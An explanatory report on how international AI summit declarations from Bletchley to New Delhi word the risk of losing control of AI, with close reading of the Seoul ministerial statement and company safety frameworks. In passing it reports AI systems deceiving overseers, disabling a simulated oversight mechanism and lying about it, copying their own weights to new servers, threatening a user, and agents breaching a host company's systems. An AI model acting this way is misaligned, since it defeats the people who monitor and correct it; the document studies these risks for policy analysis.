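# Loss-of-control wording in AI summit declarations, from Seoul in 2024 to New Delhi in 2026

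## The AI summits and what their declarations say about human control

The AI summits are international meetings where governments, joined by technology companies and researchers, discuss the benefits and risks of artificial intelligence. Britain held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Meetings followed in Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. Switzerland will host the next on 21 and 22 June 2027, with the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust", according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications in *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Swissinfo (2026) reported that the United Arab Emirates will host in 2028. The official title has changed from the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley to the AI Action Summit in Paris and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi.

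Each summit has produced a declaration or statement for the participating governments to endorse. These texts cover subjects including jobs, energy and development aid, but only some mention the possibility that an AI system might escape the control of the people responsible for it. Ministers in Seoul wrote that AI systems might evade human oversight. The Paris and New Delhi texts contain no such statement, but smaller groups of governments raised the possibility again in September and November 2026. The term "control wording" covers any passage in a declaration about AI escaping, evading or resisting human oversight.

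### What loss of control means

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control as a situation in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and people could regain it only at extreme cost or not at all. General-purpose systems, such as chatbots and software agents, can do many kinds of task. An early version of one leading chatbot told a user that it could blackmail and hack them, which nobody had intended, but this would not meet the definition because its developer could still change it or switch it off.

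Control would fail in the strict sense only if three conditions held together. The system must be able to undermine human control. It must also tend to use that ability, most likely because it is misaligned, meaning it pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. And someone must deploy it where it has the access and opportunity to do harm. The relevant abilities include deceiving people, disabling or evading monitoring, and autonomous replication and adaptation, in which a system copies itself to other computers, keeps itself running and adjusts to obstacles without human help. Researchers have seen crude versions of these abilities in laboratories. Models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. In at least one study, researchers presented a model with code and weights (the numbers that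 make up a trained model) as its own, and it copied them to new servers.

In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems fell well short of the capabilities that loss of control would require. They also reported that experts disagree deeply about the risk. Some think outcomes as extreme as human extinction are plausible, while others expect that AI will never develop the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

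Part of that assessment was soon out of date. In September 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI concluded in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* that all three conditions had been present together in a real system that summer, when AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel, which the UN General Assembly established, defines loss of control more loosely, as humans being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The stricter definition requires that control be almost impossible to regain, so it would not cover the Hugging Face breach, which came to a halt. The panel did not predict a severe case.

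Definitions of loss of control also differ in breadth. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes both people passively ceding control and AI systems actively undermining it. Bengio and colleagues limit their chapter on loss of control to the active kind, and treat over-reliance on AI mainly as a threat to human autonomy. The Seoul ministers' phrase about evading oversight also describes the active kind.

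Loss of control is different from misuse. Someone who uses a chatbot to help design a biological weapon is misusing a system that follows instructions. Before the Bletchley summit, the UK government's press release *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* contrasted such misuse with systems that "act autonomously in a way that does not align with our intentions or values". The two categories can overlap, since a person could deliberately instruct an AI system to escape control. Bengio and colleagues allow for that case, but they still classify loss of control under malfunctions and give malicious use its own chapter. The distinction matters when reading declarations because a government can write at length about AI-assisted cyberattacks without acknowledging that control could be lost.

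In arms diplomacy, "human control" also refers to how far a person must decide on the use of force. A drone that picks its own targets as its designers intended raises that question, even though nobody has lost control of it in the sense above. Governments mostly discuss this question outside the AI summits. In its *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), the UK government recorded that military AI was not the main subject on either day, and pointed to a separate summit on it that the Netherlands and South Korea co-hosted in February 2023.

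### Who writes the International AI Safety Report

The report that supplies the strict definition came out of the summits. At Bletchley, the participating countries agreed to support a "State of the Science" report on the most advanced AI, and the UK's science and technology department commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist in Montreal, to chair it. The first edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The UK AI Security Institute, a state-backed body that tests advanced models, houses the secretariat, according to a press release from the chair's office at the International AI Safety Report (2026).

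More than 30 people write the report, and Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl were the lead writers of the second edition. The writers take comments from an advisory panel. Twenty-nine nations, the UN, the EU and the OECD (a club of mostly rich economies) each nominated one member, according to Bengio and colleagues on the chair's website. The list of nominators includes China but not the United States.

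The advisers that governments send give only technical feedback, and the writers have full discretion over the content. The report makes no specific policy recommendations and, according to its disclaimer, does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it. A government therefore accepts the report's account of loss of control only by signing a text that governments wrote themselves, not merely by sending an adviser.

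### How governments write a declaration

The host government drafts the declaration, circulates it among the governments it has invited, collects their objections and produces a version that it hopes most of them can accept. The governments normally don't vote on it. A government that dislikes the text can negotiate for different wording or decline to sign.

Leaks show parts of the drafting process. About two weeks before Bletchley, Fortune (2023) published a Bloomberg report that Britain had circulated a draft communiqué to attendees and that officials still aimed to settle the final wording. Transformer's *Leaked*, an article by a news site that covers AI policy, reproduces a draft of the Paris statement dated 30 January 2025, eleven days before that summit opened. The draft begins "Participants from XX countries", with the number not yet filled in. Countries can also join a declaration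 after the summit, as New Zealand did with the Bletchley Declaration in October 2024, almost a year later.

These texts are not binding treaties, so no parliament has to ratify them, no court can enforce them, and a government that ignores what it signed breaks no international law. Critics can still quote the text against that government. When the Paris draft leaked, Transformer compared it with the Bletchley sentence on control and a Seoul pledge on thresholds (levels of risk at which a model would be too dangerous without further safeguards), and reported that the draft followed up on neither.

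The signatories take on no legal duty, so much of a declaration's meaning depends on its verbs. Signatories use "resolve" and "commit" to say they intend to do something, and "affirm" to state a shared conviction. With "recognize", they accept that something is true or necessary but promise nothing. "Note" and "take note" are weaker still, because the signatories only acknowledge that something exists, without giving an opinion on it. This ranking is a diplomatic habit rather than a formal rule, and what follows the verb can matter as much as the verb.

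The Paris draft uses "commend" for the role of the Bletchley and Seoul summits in advancing cooperation on AI safety, but only "note" for the voluntary commitments launched there. A government that had never liked those commitments could sign that sentence. At Bletchley, governments used "resolve" for supporting an international network of research on AI safety and "note" for the potential risks from AI's ability to generate deceptive content.

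### The Bletchley wording

Before its 2023 AI Safety Summit, the UK government issued an introduction that named misuse and loss of control as the two categories of risk to focus on. One of the first day's roundtables, chaired by Singapore's communications minister Josephine Teo, was entirely about loss of control. According to the chairs' notes, which the UK government published in *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), Teo's group found current systems relatively easy to control and thought it unclear whether anyone could ever develop systems that would "substantially evade human oversight and control". The group also saw too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from future systems, and mentioned greater restrictions on some development, perhaps a pause, as a possible response.

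The National's *Rishi Sunak's AI summit set to highlight risk of catastrophic harm* (2023) quotes a leaked early draft of the Bletchley Declaration, which said AI systems could "seek to increase their own influence" and "reduce human control". Neither phrase is in the final text, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). In its paragraph on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), governments agreed that substantial risks may arise from intentional misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".

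Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration. The countries were Australia, Brazil, Canada, Chile, China, France, Germany, India, Indonesia, Ireland, Israel, Italy, Japan, Kenya, the Netherlands, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, Switzerland, Türkiye, Ukraine, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. The United States and China endorsed the same sentence about control, as did the countries later chosen to host summits in Seoul, Paris, New Delhi and Geneva.

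The sentence commits the governments to little, though. "Issues" could be almost anything. "Alignment with human intent" refers to whether a system pursues the aims people meant it to pursue, so the phrase covers a chatbot that misreads an instruction as well as a system that resists being switched off. The sentence's subject is "risks" and its verb is "may arise", so the governments do not affirm or resolve anything in it.

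A statement that AI systems may evade human oversight describes something a system might do against the people trying to watch it. This claim is narrower than saying that control has "issues", and researchers can look for evidence of it. A government that signs it has accepted that an AI system might work against its overseers, which goes much further than accepting that there are "issues" with control.

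The vaguer phrase, "issues of control", probably made agreement easier. Teo's roundtable had left open whether systems of that kind were possible, and governments on either side of that question could accept the phrase. The final text kept the draft's most alarming adjective, citing the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", but dropped the description of AI systems seeking influence. The two versions do not show which delegation asked for the deletion.

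### Four questions for comparing the texts

These texts differ so much in length and purpose that they are hard to rank by general impression. The four questions in the table cover the differences that matter for control wording. For each question, the table gives the criteria for a yes and the result for the Bletchley Declaration.

| Question | What earns a yes | Bletchley, November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
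| Do the governments name the risk? | A plain reference to people losing control of AI, or to AI escaping it | In part: "issues of control" |
| Do they name a mechanism? | Something a system would do, such as evading oversight, copying itself or resisting shutdown | No |
| Do they call it severe? | A word such as "severe" or "catastrophic" that applies to this risk | Indirectly: "catastrophic" applies to frontier AI in general |
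| Do they promise action? | A task that the governments themselves take on to deal with this risk | In part: research and cooperation on frontier risks as a whole |

The last row needs the most judgement. At Bletchley the governments resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on the risks of frontier AI, and "as appropriate" lets each of them decide whether to act at all. In the declaration's other mention of "issues of control", the governments "encourage" developers to be open about their plans for preventing such issues. That encouragement is not a promise by the governments themselves, so it does not count in that row.

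The four answers are not combined into a single score. Ministers can describe a mechanism in detail without promising anything, or set up a research programme without naming the danger that prompted it, and a score would not show which they had done.

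## The Seoul ministerial statement of May 2024

At Bletchley, governments agreed that frontier AI might bring "issues of control", but did not describe what a system would do to cause them. Ministers described this six months later at the AI Seoul Summit, which South Korea and the United Kingdom co-hosted on 21 and 22 May 2024. Heads of government met online on the first day and issued the Seoul Declaration, with an annex on scientific cooperation. The next day ministers met in person in Seoul, and 27 countries and the EU agreed a longer text, the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024).

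The loss-of-control wording is in paragraph 1.4, where the ministers "recognize" that severe risks could come from a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight". They list the ways a model might do this as "safeguard circumvention, manipulation and deception, or autonomous replication and adaptation", and add the condition "without explicit human approval or permission". They also call for more data on highly autonomous systems and accept the need to prevent "misuse or misalignment", with help from developers.

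### The wording of paragraph 1.4

A capability is something a model can do if it tries or is asked to, while a propensity is something it tends to do. One model might write a convincing lie on request but never lie to its developers unprompted. Another might tend to hide its mistakes, but so clumsily that any reviewer would notice. Researchers test for capabilities and propensities separately. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes, distinguishes tests for dangerous capabilities from "alignment evaluations", which check whether a model is inclined to use such capabilities for harm.

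The ministers wrote "capability or propensity", so either is enough for a severe risk. *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the first full edition of the scientific report that governments had commissioned at Bletchley, sets a stricter test for loss of control itself, requiring both the ability to undermine control and the use of that ability. The ministers' looser test makes sense in a list of warning signs, since a government would want to know that a model could evade its overseers before finding out whether it would.

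Evading oversight is less serious than loss of control, because a system might evade its monitors for an hour before somebody catches it and shuts it down. The ministers did not use the words "loss of control" or write that people might be unable to regain control. They also hedged twice, writing that severe risks "could" come from a "potential" capability.

"Safeguard circumvention" usually refers to users getting past the filters, monitoring software and access limits that developers put around a model, for example by wording a request so that a chatbot answers a question it should refuse. Paragraph 1.2 covers that case with the phrase "robustness against malicious adversarial attacks and manipulation". Paragraph 1.4 is about AI systems getting around the safeguards themselves. It also uses "manipulation" for models manipulating people, rather than for people manipulating models as in 1.2.

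Deception can defeat oversight without tampering with any safeguard. If a model behaves well only during tests, or gives a false account of what it did, the monitoring software works as designed but the people reading the results still reach the wrong conclusion.

The ministers' term "autonomous replication and adaptation" comes from *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), where it also includes acquiring resources. The researchers tested for this danger by building four simple agents, which were language models connected to tools that let them act on a computer. The agents could complete only the easiest of 12 tasks relevant to the ability. The researchers warned that this did not rule out the ability in the near future. They expected that fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) could make agents based on the existing models much more competent,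 and they thought developers would need to test the next generation of models during training.

The condition about human approval excludes ordinary computing, such as a company having an AI agent start extra copies of itself to share a large job. The condition probably applies only to replication and adaptation, because deceiving overseers with their permission would hardly count as deception, although the grammar allows it to cover all the routes. It also excludes the deliberate release of a self-copying system, because whoever released it would have given explicit approval. That release would fall under "misuse" in the next sentence instead. The ministers did not specify whose approval counts, so "human" could mean the developer, a customer or someone who had stolen the model.

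Ministers "note the importance" of gathering more data on systems with "highly advanced agentic capabilities", meaning those that can pursue a goal through many steps with little supervision. "Note" is the weakest verb in that paragraph of the statement, and ministers assign nobody to gather the data. They had reason to want more data. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), the interim edition published just before the summit, lists society losing control of AI among the risks that "could emerge", and adds that researchers disagree about how likely this is. Eight months later, the full edition still reported only "modest advancement" towards the abilities a system would need for this to happen.

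However, ministers linked prevention and the data with the words "at the same time as", so prevention did not have to wait for the data. They used the same construction in paragraph W3, near the end of the statement. The wording reads like a compromise between governments that wanted more evidence and governments that wanted action, though the published documents do not show that any delegation took either position.

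The word "misalignment" goes clearly beyond the vaguer Bletchley phrase about "alignment with human intent". By adding it to "misuse", which would have covered terrorists and criminals, the Seoul ministers accepted that they also had to prevent systems from pursuing aims nobody had given them. Their remedy is weaker. They would work with developers on safeguards, and their only example is "the capacity for meaningful human oversight". But the system described in the statement's previous sentence might evade oversight, and the ministers did not explain how anyone would oversee a system that was good at avoiding it.

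### Comparison with chemical and biological weapons

The only other severe risk the ministers named, in paragraph 1.3, is a model's capability to "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. The sentences on this risk and on oversight both contain the words "such severe risks could be posed by the potential model or system capability", so the ministers did not rank one danger above the other.

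In paragraph 1.3, on weapons, ministers "affirm" the importance of acting consistently with the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention and UN Security Council Resolution 1540. The two conventions ban the weapons. The resolution, adopted in 2004, requires states to keep such weapons and their "means of delivery" away from "non-state actors", and paragraph 1.3 uses both terms. A chatbot that helped a terrorist culture a pathogen would therefore be a new route to something states had already agreed to prevent. No treaty dealt with AI systems that evade the people responsible for them, and paragraph 1.4, which covers such systems, cites none. The ministers could point only to cooperation with the companies that build them.

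Paragraph 1.3 also involves a person who intends the harm, which is probably why the word "propensity" does not appear there. The model's help must be meaningful, which gives a rough measure of seriousness and would exclude a chatbot that merely repeats a textbook. Paragraph 1.4 has no such measure. A model that misreports one test result and a model that copies itself to a thousand servers have both evaded oversight, so somebody would have to decide how much evasion makes a risk severe.

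### The promise of thresholds

That decision was part of the work the ministers set themselves in paragraphs 1.2 and W3. In 1.2 they recognize governments' role in setting up frameworks to manage the risks of frontier models, and in promoting credible outside evaluations of any that could pose severe risks. They also acknowledge a role, shared with companies, academics and civil society, in identifying thresholds at which the risks "would be severe without appropriate mitigations". Under this wording, a model could cross a threshold and still be acceptable if its developer had added adequate safeguards.

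The ministers also list factors that an assessment may take into account, including "capabilities, limitations and propensities", safeguards, foreseeable uses and misuses, and the model's deployment context. An assessment using these factors could cover all three conditions that the 2026 scientific report sets for loss of control: ability, tendency and opportunity.

W3 goes further than recognizing a role, which does not commit a government to anything. In it, ministers "plan to collaborate" with the same partners to identify thresholds and to define the capabilities that could pose severe risks, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the next summit in France, which was less than nine months away. The ministers named no body to write the proposals and no consequence for a model that crossed a threshold, and "for consideration" left every government free to reject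 the proposals. They also planned to define dangerous capabilities but not dangerous propensities. This omission hardly matters for chemical weapons, but it does for systems that evade oversight, where paragraph 1.4 had named both.

*New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI*, a UK government press release from the closing day, described the statement as the first time countries had agreed to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI. The release also said countries had "committed to working with companies to implement appropriate safeguards", although the ministers had only acknowledged that this was necessary. Michelle Donelan, the UK technology secretary, presented the plan alongside the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies had signed the day before. She said companies would establish thresholds beyond which they would not release a model, and countries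 would "collaborate to set thresholds where risks become severe".

Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* remarked that the ministers' statement lacked specificity, though its headline was about 27 nations setting "red lines", a term the ministers did not use. Specifics would have been hard to agree on. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told reporters in Seoul that he had asked everyone at the summit what safety meant to them and got a different answer from each, according to an AFP report in The Star, *Govts, tech firms vow to cooperate against AI risks at Seoul summit*.

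### What the leaders signed the day before

The leaders' Seoul Declaration and its annex contain nothing like paragraph 1.4 of the ministerial statement. In the declaration, the leaders of ten countries and the EU refer to a "broad range of risks from AI" without naming any severe risk. In the annex, they set out how AI safety institutes and similar bodies could share test methods, data and information about models. Neither text mentions deception, misalignment, evasion of oversight, or chemical or biological weapons. All three documents are available together in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

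The leaders came closest to loss-of-control wording when their declaration restated support for putting into practice the Hiroshima Process code of conduct, a voluntary code for AI developers that the G7 countries had agreed in October 2023. The code, as published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists risks for developers to watch, including models "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating'". The declaration itself does not mention this entry.

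Ministers from all ten countries signed the longer statement the next day, so the leaders' omission does not show that they objected to the idea. The leaders had set out general priorities (safety, innovation and inclusivity), and the ministers wrote that they would focus on "actionable items" to carry them out. Still, the heads of government did not themselves sign the claim that AI might evade human oversight.

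The same four questions that the Bletchley Declaration met earlier give very different results for the two Seoul texts.

| Question | Leaders' declaration and annex, 21 May 2024 | Ministers' statement, 22 May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Do the governments name the risk? | No | Yes: "evade human oversight" |
| Do they name a mechanism? | No | Yes: circumventing safeguards, manipulation and deception, autonomous replication and adaptation |
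| Do they call it severe? | No | Yes: "severe risks" applies to it directly |
| Do they promise action? | In part: cooperation on AI safety science in general | Yes, weakly: a plan to identify thresholds, with proposals before the summit in France |

### Where the wording came from

The published record does not show who proposed paragraph 1.4. South Korea's science minister, Lee Jong-Ho, co-chaired the ministers' session with Donelan of the United Kingdom. As hosts, the two governments would normally have prepared the draft. The programme, the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), lists the session's topics but not the statement's drafters.

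The two hosts stressed different things in public. Before the summit, Wang Yun-jong, a South Korean deputy national security director, said the agenda would expand from safety to innovation and inclusivity (Nam, 2024, *AI Seoul Summit to explore ideas on safety, innovation, inclusivity*). Afterwards, the British press release mentioned evasion of oversight in its opening paragraph. The Asia Business Daily's *Promoting Low-Power AI Semiconductors*, a South Korean account of the same statement, covered intellectual property, energy-saving chips and fair sharing of benefits, but not evasion. Lee's comments in the British release were partly about low-power chips.

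Both hosts seem to have been concerned about loss of control, so the control wording may not reflect British priorities alone. In their forewords to the interim scientific report, South Korea's minister, Lee, warned of "autonomous systems exceeding human control", while Britain's, Donelan, referred only to "downside risks and harms". Nam also quotes a senior official in the South Korean presidential office who expected "noticeable progress" in defining the risks and how to assess them.

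The closest earlier wording is in the Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), issued two days before the Bletchley summit opened. The order defines a "dual-use foundation model" as a large model that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security. It gives three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". Paragraph 1.4 also mentions evasion, human oversight and deception alongside weapons.

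The G7 code from the same month lists self-replication, and its entry on weapons mentions "non-state actors", as paragraph 1.3 does. Information Age's *G7 warns of AI self-replication risk* called the code a tacit endorsement of the controversial view that AI might threaten humanity's existence as nuclear war does. All seven G7 countries later signed the Seoul statement. But the statement's paragraphs on severe risks do not mention offensive cyber capabilities, which both the American order and the G7 code include.

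Other phrases come from people who test models. "Autonomous replication and adaptation" was first the name of a set of evaluation tasks, and the contrast between capability and propensity matches the two kinds of test in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. The interim scientific report reached ministers through more official channels. Its summary lists "AI-enabled hacking or biological attacks" beside society losing control. Under the programme, ministers were to draw on the report in their safety session, and they noted its publication in paragraph W2. An advisory panel with members from 30 countries, the EU and the UN had already commented on the full draft, which meant that many of the governments in Seoul had a nominee who knew its contents. These nominees included Saif Khan of the US Commerce Department and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

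In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing as the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) and also called for outright prohibitions, in the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). One of its five red lines rules out systems that can copy or improve themselves "without explicit human approval and assistance". The ministers' statement uses a very similar phrase, "without explicit human approval or permission". Another red line rules out systems that can consistently mislead their designers or regulators about whether they might cross the other lines.

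The scientists wanted no system to be able to copy itself unaided, while the ministers described unapproved copying as a possible source of severe risk and prohibited nothing. The ministers also left out self-improvement and the scientists' red line against AI systems seeking undue power and influence. Governments had already dropped a similar idea from the Bletchley draft.

Brian Tse, head of the Beijing-based organisation Concordia AI, raised the red lines on deception and replication in the ministers' session. Tse also proposed protocols that would take effect when a system crossed a threshold, such as compulsory human oversight until its developer had proved it safe. Ministers adopted their statement the same day, so the speech probably came too late to influence the text, which contains no such protocols.

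Similar wording is weak evidence of who borrowed from whom, because the same people worked on several of these documents. Yoshua Bengio chaired the interim report and attended the Beijing meeting. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI helped write the report, and Paul Christiano advised on it before joining the US AI Safety Institute. A phrase could have reached the negotiators through any of them, or through an official who had read the papers.

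The statement uses the spelling "recognize" throughout, except in W3, where the ministers "recognise" the need for proactive measures. Someone used to British spelling may have written or amended that sentence, but that person could as easily have been an official from Australia, India or New Zealand as one from Britain. The spelling provides no evidence about paragraph 1.4.

### Who signed, and China's absence

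The ministers who agreed the statement represented Australia, Canada, Chile, France, Germany, India, Indonesia, Israel, Italy, Japan, Kenya, Mexico, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, Switzerland, Türkiye, Ukraine, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. A representative of the European Union joined them.

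The countries that endorsed the statement include France and India, which hosted the next two summits, and the United States, home to most of the leading AI developers. All three had already recognized the risk of losing control of AI when the Paris and New Delhi texts omitted it.

The list of signatories at Seoul added Mexico and New Zealand to the original Bletchley list and dropped Brazil, Ireland and China. Ireland was still covered in a sense, because the EU signed. Chinese officials attended the summit. The participants list, which the UK government also published as *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), names 20 governments, and China is the only one that did not sign. Eight countries not on the participants list did sign: Chile, Indonesia, Israel, Kenya, Mexico, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Nigeria.

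MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024), published on the day, reported that China attended the ministers' meetings but was not part of the agreements. The Independent also reported that China took part but did not sign. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *South Korea's Tech Prowess Takes Centre Stage at AI Seoul Summit* says Chinese representatives signed the ministerial statement. This is almost certainly a mistake, since neither the statement's preamble nor the British list of signatories includes China.

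None of these accounts explains why China did not endorse the statement. The UK government wrote only that China "engaged in today's discussions on AI safety" and that the UK looked forward to more engagement. The organisers had not invited China to the leaders' session, which might have made it less willing to endorse a statement that built on that session. But *The AI Seoul Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the same arrangement at Bletchley, where China signed the declaration.

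There is also no good evidence that the control wording was the obstacle for China. Two months earlier, the scientists at the Beijing meeting had presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. Enthusiasm at a meeting with scientists does not establish a negotiating position, and China may still have disliked paragraph 1.4. But it could just as plausibly have objected to the plan for shared thresholds, the call for outside evaluations of frontier models, or something that never appeared in the published text.

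## What governments and companies did after Seoul

In Seoul, ministers planned to identify thresholds for severe risk and develop proposals before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. No threshold proposal from the governments ever appeared in public. Companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit too, explaining how they would test for severe risks and what they would do if they found them. Twelve companies eventually published one.

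### The governments' work on thresholds

The ministers had not named anyone to write the proposals. The network of AI safety institutes was an obvious candidate, since the leaders had said in Seoul that they aimed to build it. But the annex stating that aim, which the UK government published as the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), does not mention thresholds.

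The network first met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024, with members from nine countries and the European Commission. In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described the members as technical organisations. The U.S. Department of Commerce highlighted four results: the mission statement, more than $11 million for research on synthetic content (such as AI-generated images and recordings), findings from a first joint testing exercise, and a joint statement on risk. ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024) lists risk assessment as one of the meeting's three priorities. The joint statement came closest to what the ministers had planned, although institutes can agree on how to assess a model without agreeing on what level of risk is unacceptable.

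The OECD worked on thresholds more directly, running a public consultation and an expert survey between August and October 2024 with researchers from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the University of Oxford. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports that 166 of the 379 invited experts took part. The survey distinguished several kinds of threshold. For example, a capability threshold specifies what a model can do and which safeguards would then be adequate, while a red line rules out an ability regardless of safeguards.

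Participants generally agreed that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds, that governments should be able to enforce them, and that neither companies nor governments should set them alone. They also wanted companies to disclose when a model crossed a threshold, but they could not agree on what else a company should do then, how to justify a particular threshold, or how many there should be. Some doubted that thresholds were a suitable tool, and the researchers acknowledged that their questions may have implied that thresholds were desirable.

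An OECD expert group heard preliminary results in November 2024, according to a meeting summary (OECD, 2025). The full report came out in August 2025, six months after the Paris summit, and Schuett and colleagues still thought it "unclear what specific thresholds would be appropriate".

Three days before the summit in France opened, the OECD and the UK AI Safety Institute held a two-hour session outside Paris on the Seoul promise. Their announcement, the OECD's *Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2025), cited the ambition that 27 countries and the EU had agreed in Seoul. The speakers came from companies, research groups and public bodies, including the OECD's nuclear safety division.

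OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, a blog post about the discussion, explains why participants found it hard to borrow thresholds from older industries. American aviation rules limit failures that would prevent a safe landing to about one per billion flight hours. Frontier AI has no comparable accident record, and a general-purpose system can fail in so many ways that the risk is hard to estimate. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began discussing thresholds for it. Some participants warned against holding every danger to the same standard of evidence, because cybercrime was an established problem and autonomy risks were "more novel".

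The organisers listed "What actions should be taken if thresholds are crossed?" among their open questions, and wrote that the discussions had "started this urgent process". The ministers had meant to have proposals ready by then. An unpublished draft may exist, but the public record contains no government proposal on evasion of oversight for discussion in Paris.

### What the companies promised

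The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are more demanding than the ministers' plan. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes the main terms. Companies commit to assess the risks of their frontier models throughout the models' lives, including before deployment. They must set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" without adequate safeguards, and explain what they will do if a model reaches one. They also promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep the risks below the thresholds.

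However, each company chooses its own thresholds, so a company could write a framework entirely about weapons and hacking.

Sixteen companies signed the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) in May 2024, and four more joined later, with the last additions recorded on 7 February 2025. Signatories without a safety framework were to publish one before the Paris summit. When the deadline passed, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that ten of the original sixteen had not publicly met every part of the commitment. It gave six of them an F, and its highest grade, a B-, went to Anthropic.

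METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025), the latest count of all 20 signatories, lists twelve with a published framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, is not a neutral observer, since it proposed the idea of such frameworks in 2023.

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names six signatories that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices, but METR counts neither among the twelve. Mistral and Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.ai, still had no published framework in June 2026, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks, finished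 collecting evidence on nine large developers. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) records that seven of the nine had signed in Seoul and that the other five signatories had published frameworks.

### Which frameworks cover loss of control

METR also compared the dangers that each framework covered in December 2025. Only some companies treated autonomy or loss of control as a separate danger.

| Coverage in December 2025 | Companies |
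|---|---|
| Loss of control, misalignment, advanced autonomy or self-replication, with thresholds | Google DeepMind, Magic, Microsoft, xAI |
| Loss of control, but no capability threshold | Naver |
| Automated AI research or AI self-improvement only | Amazon, Anthropic, OpenAI |
| None of these | Cohere, G42, Meta, Nvidia |

Magic, which develops coding models, uses the ministers' term "autonomous replication and adaptation" in its policy. The company gives an illustrative level of ability at which a model would need strong safeguards, and commits to developing detailed tests before it deploys a frontier coding model. If a model reached that level before the safeguards were ready, Magic would have to halt development.

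Magic's policy depends heavily on tests that the company had not yet written when it adopted the policy. Its threshold covers what a model can do but not what it tends to do, whereas the ministers had named both. xAI's thresholds do include tendencies, such as a propensity to deceive users, but the Future of Life Institute found no procedure linking a breach of them to a decision about deployment.

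Company frameworks covered loss of control more widely in 2026. By April, Meta's new framework included it, and Anthropic's had a threshold for models with opportunities for "high-stakes sabotage".

The safeguards are less developed than the thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, drawn partly from aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that combined the best practice of all its peers would have scored 54%. The researchers accepted that low scores may be natural in such a young field, but they called mitigations for loss of control "vastly underdeveloped" because companies mostly described research they hoped to do.

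Some companies have since weakened the promise to stop. The Future of Life Institute says that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a danger threshold, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. Anthropic's February 2026 revision replaced binding commitments, including one on pausing, with recommendations for the whole industry that it does not promise to follow alone. That is hard to reconcile with what it signed in Seoul. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, so a quoted commitment may be out of date.

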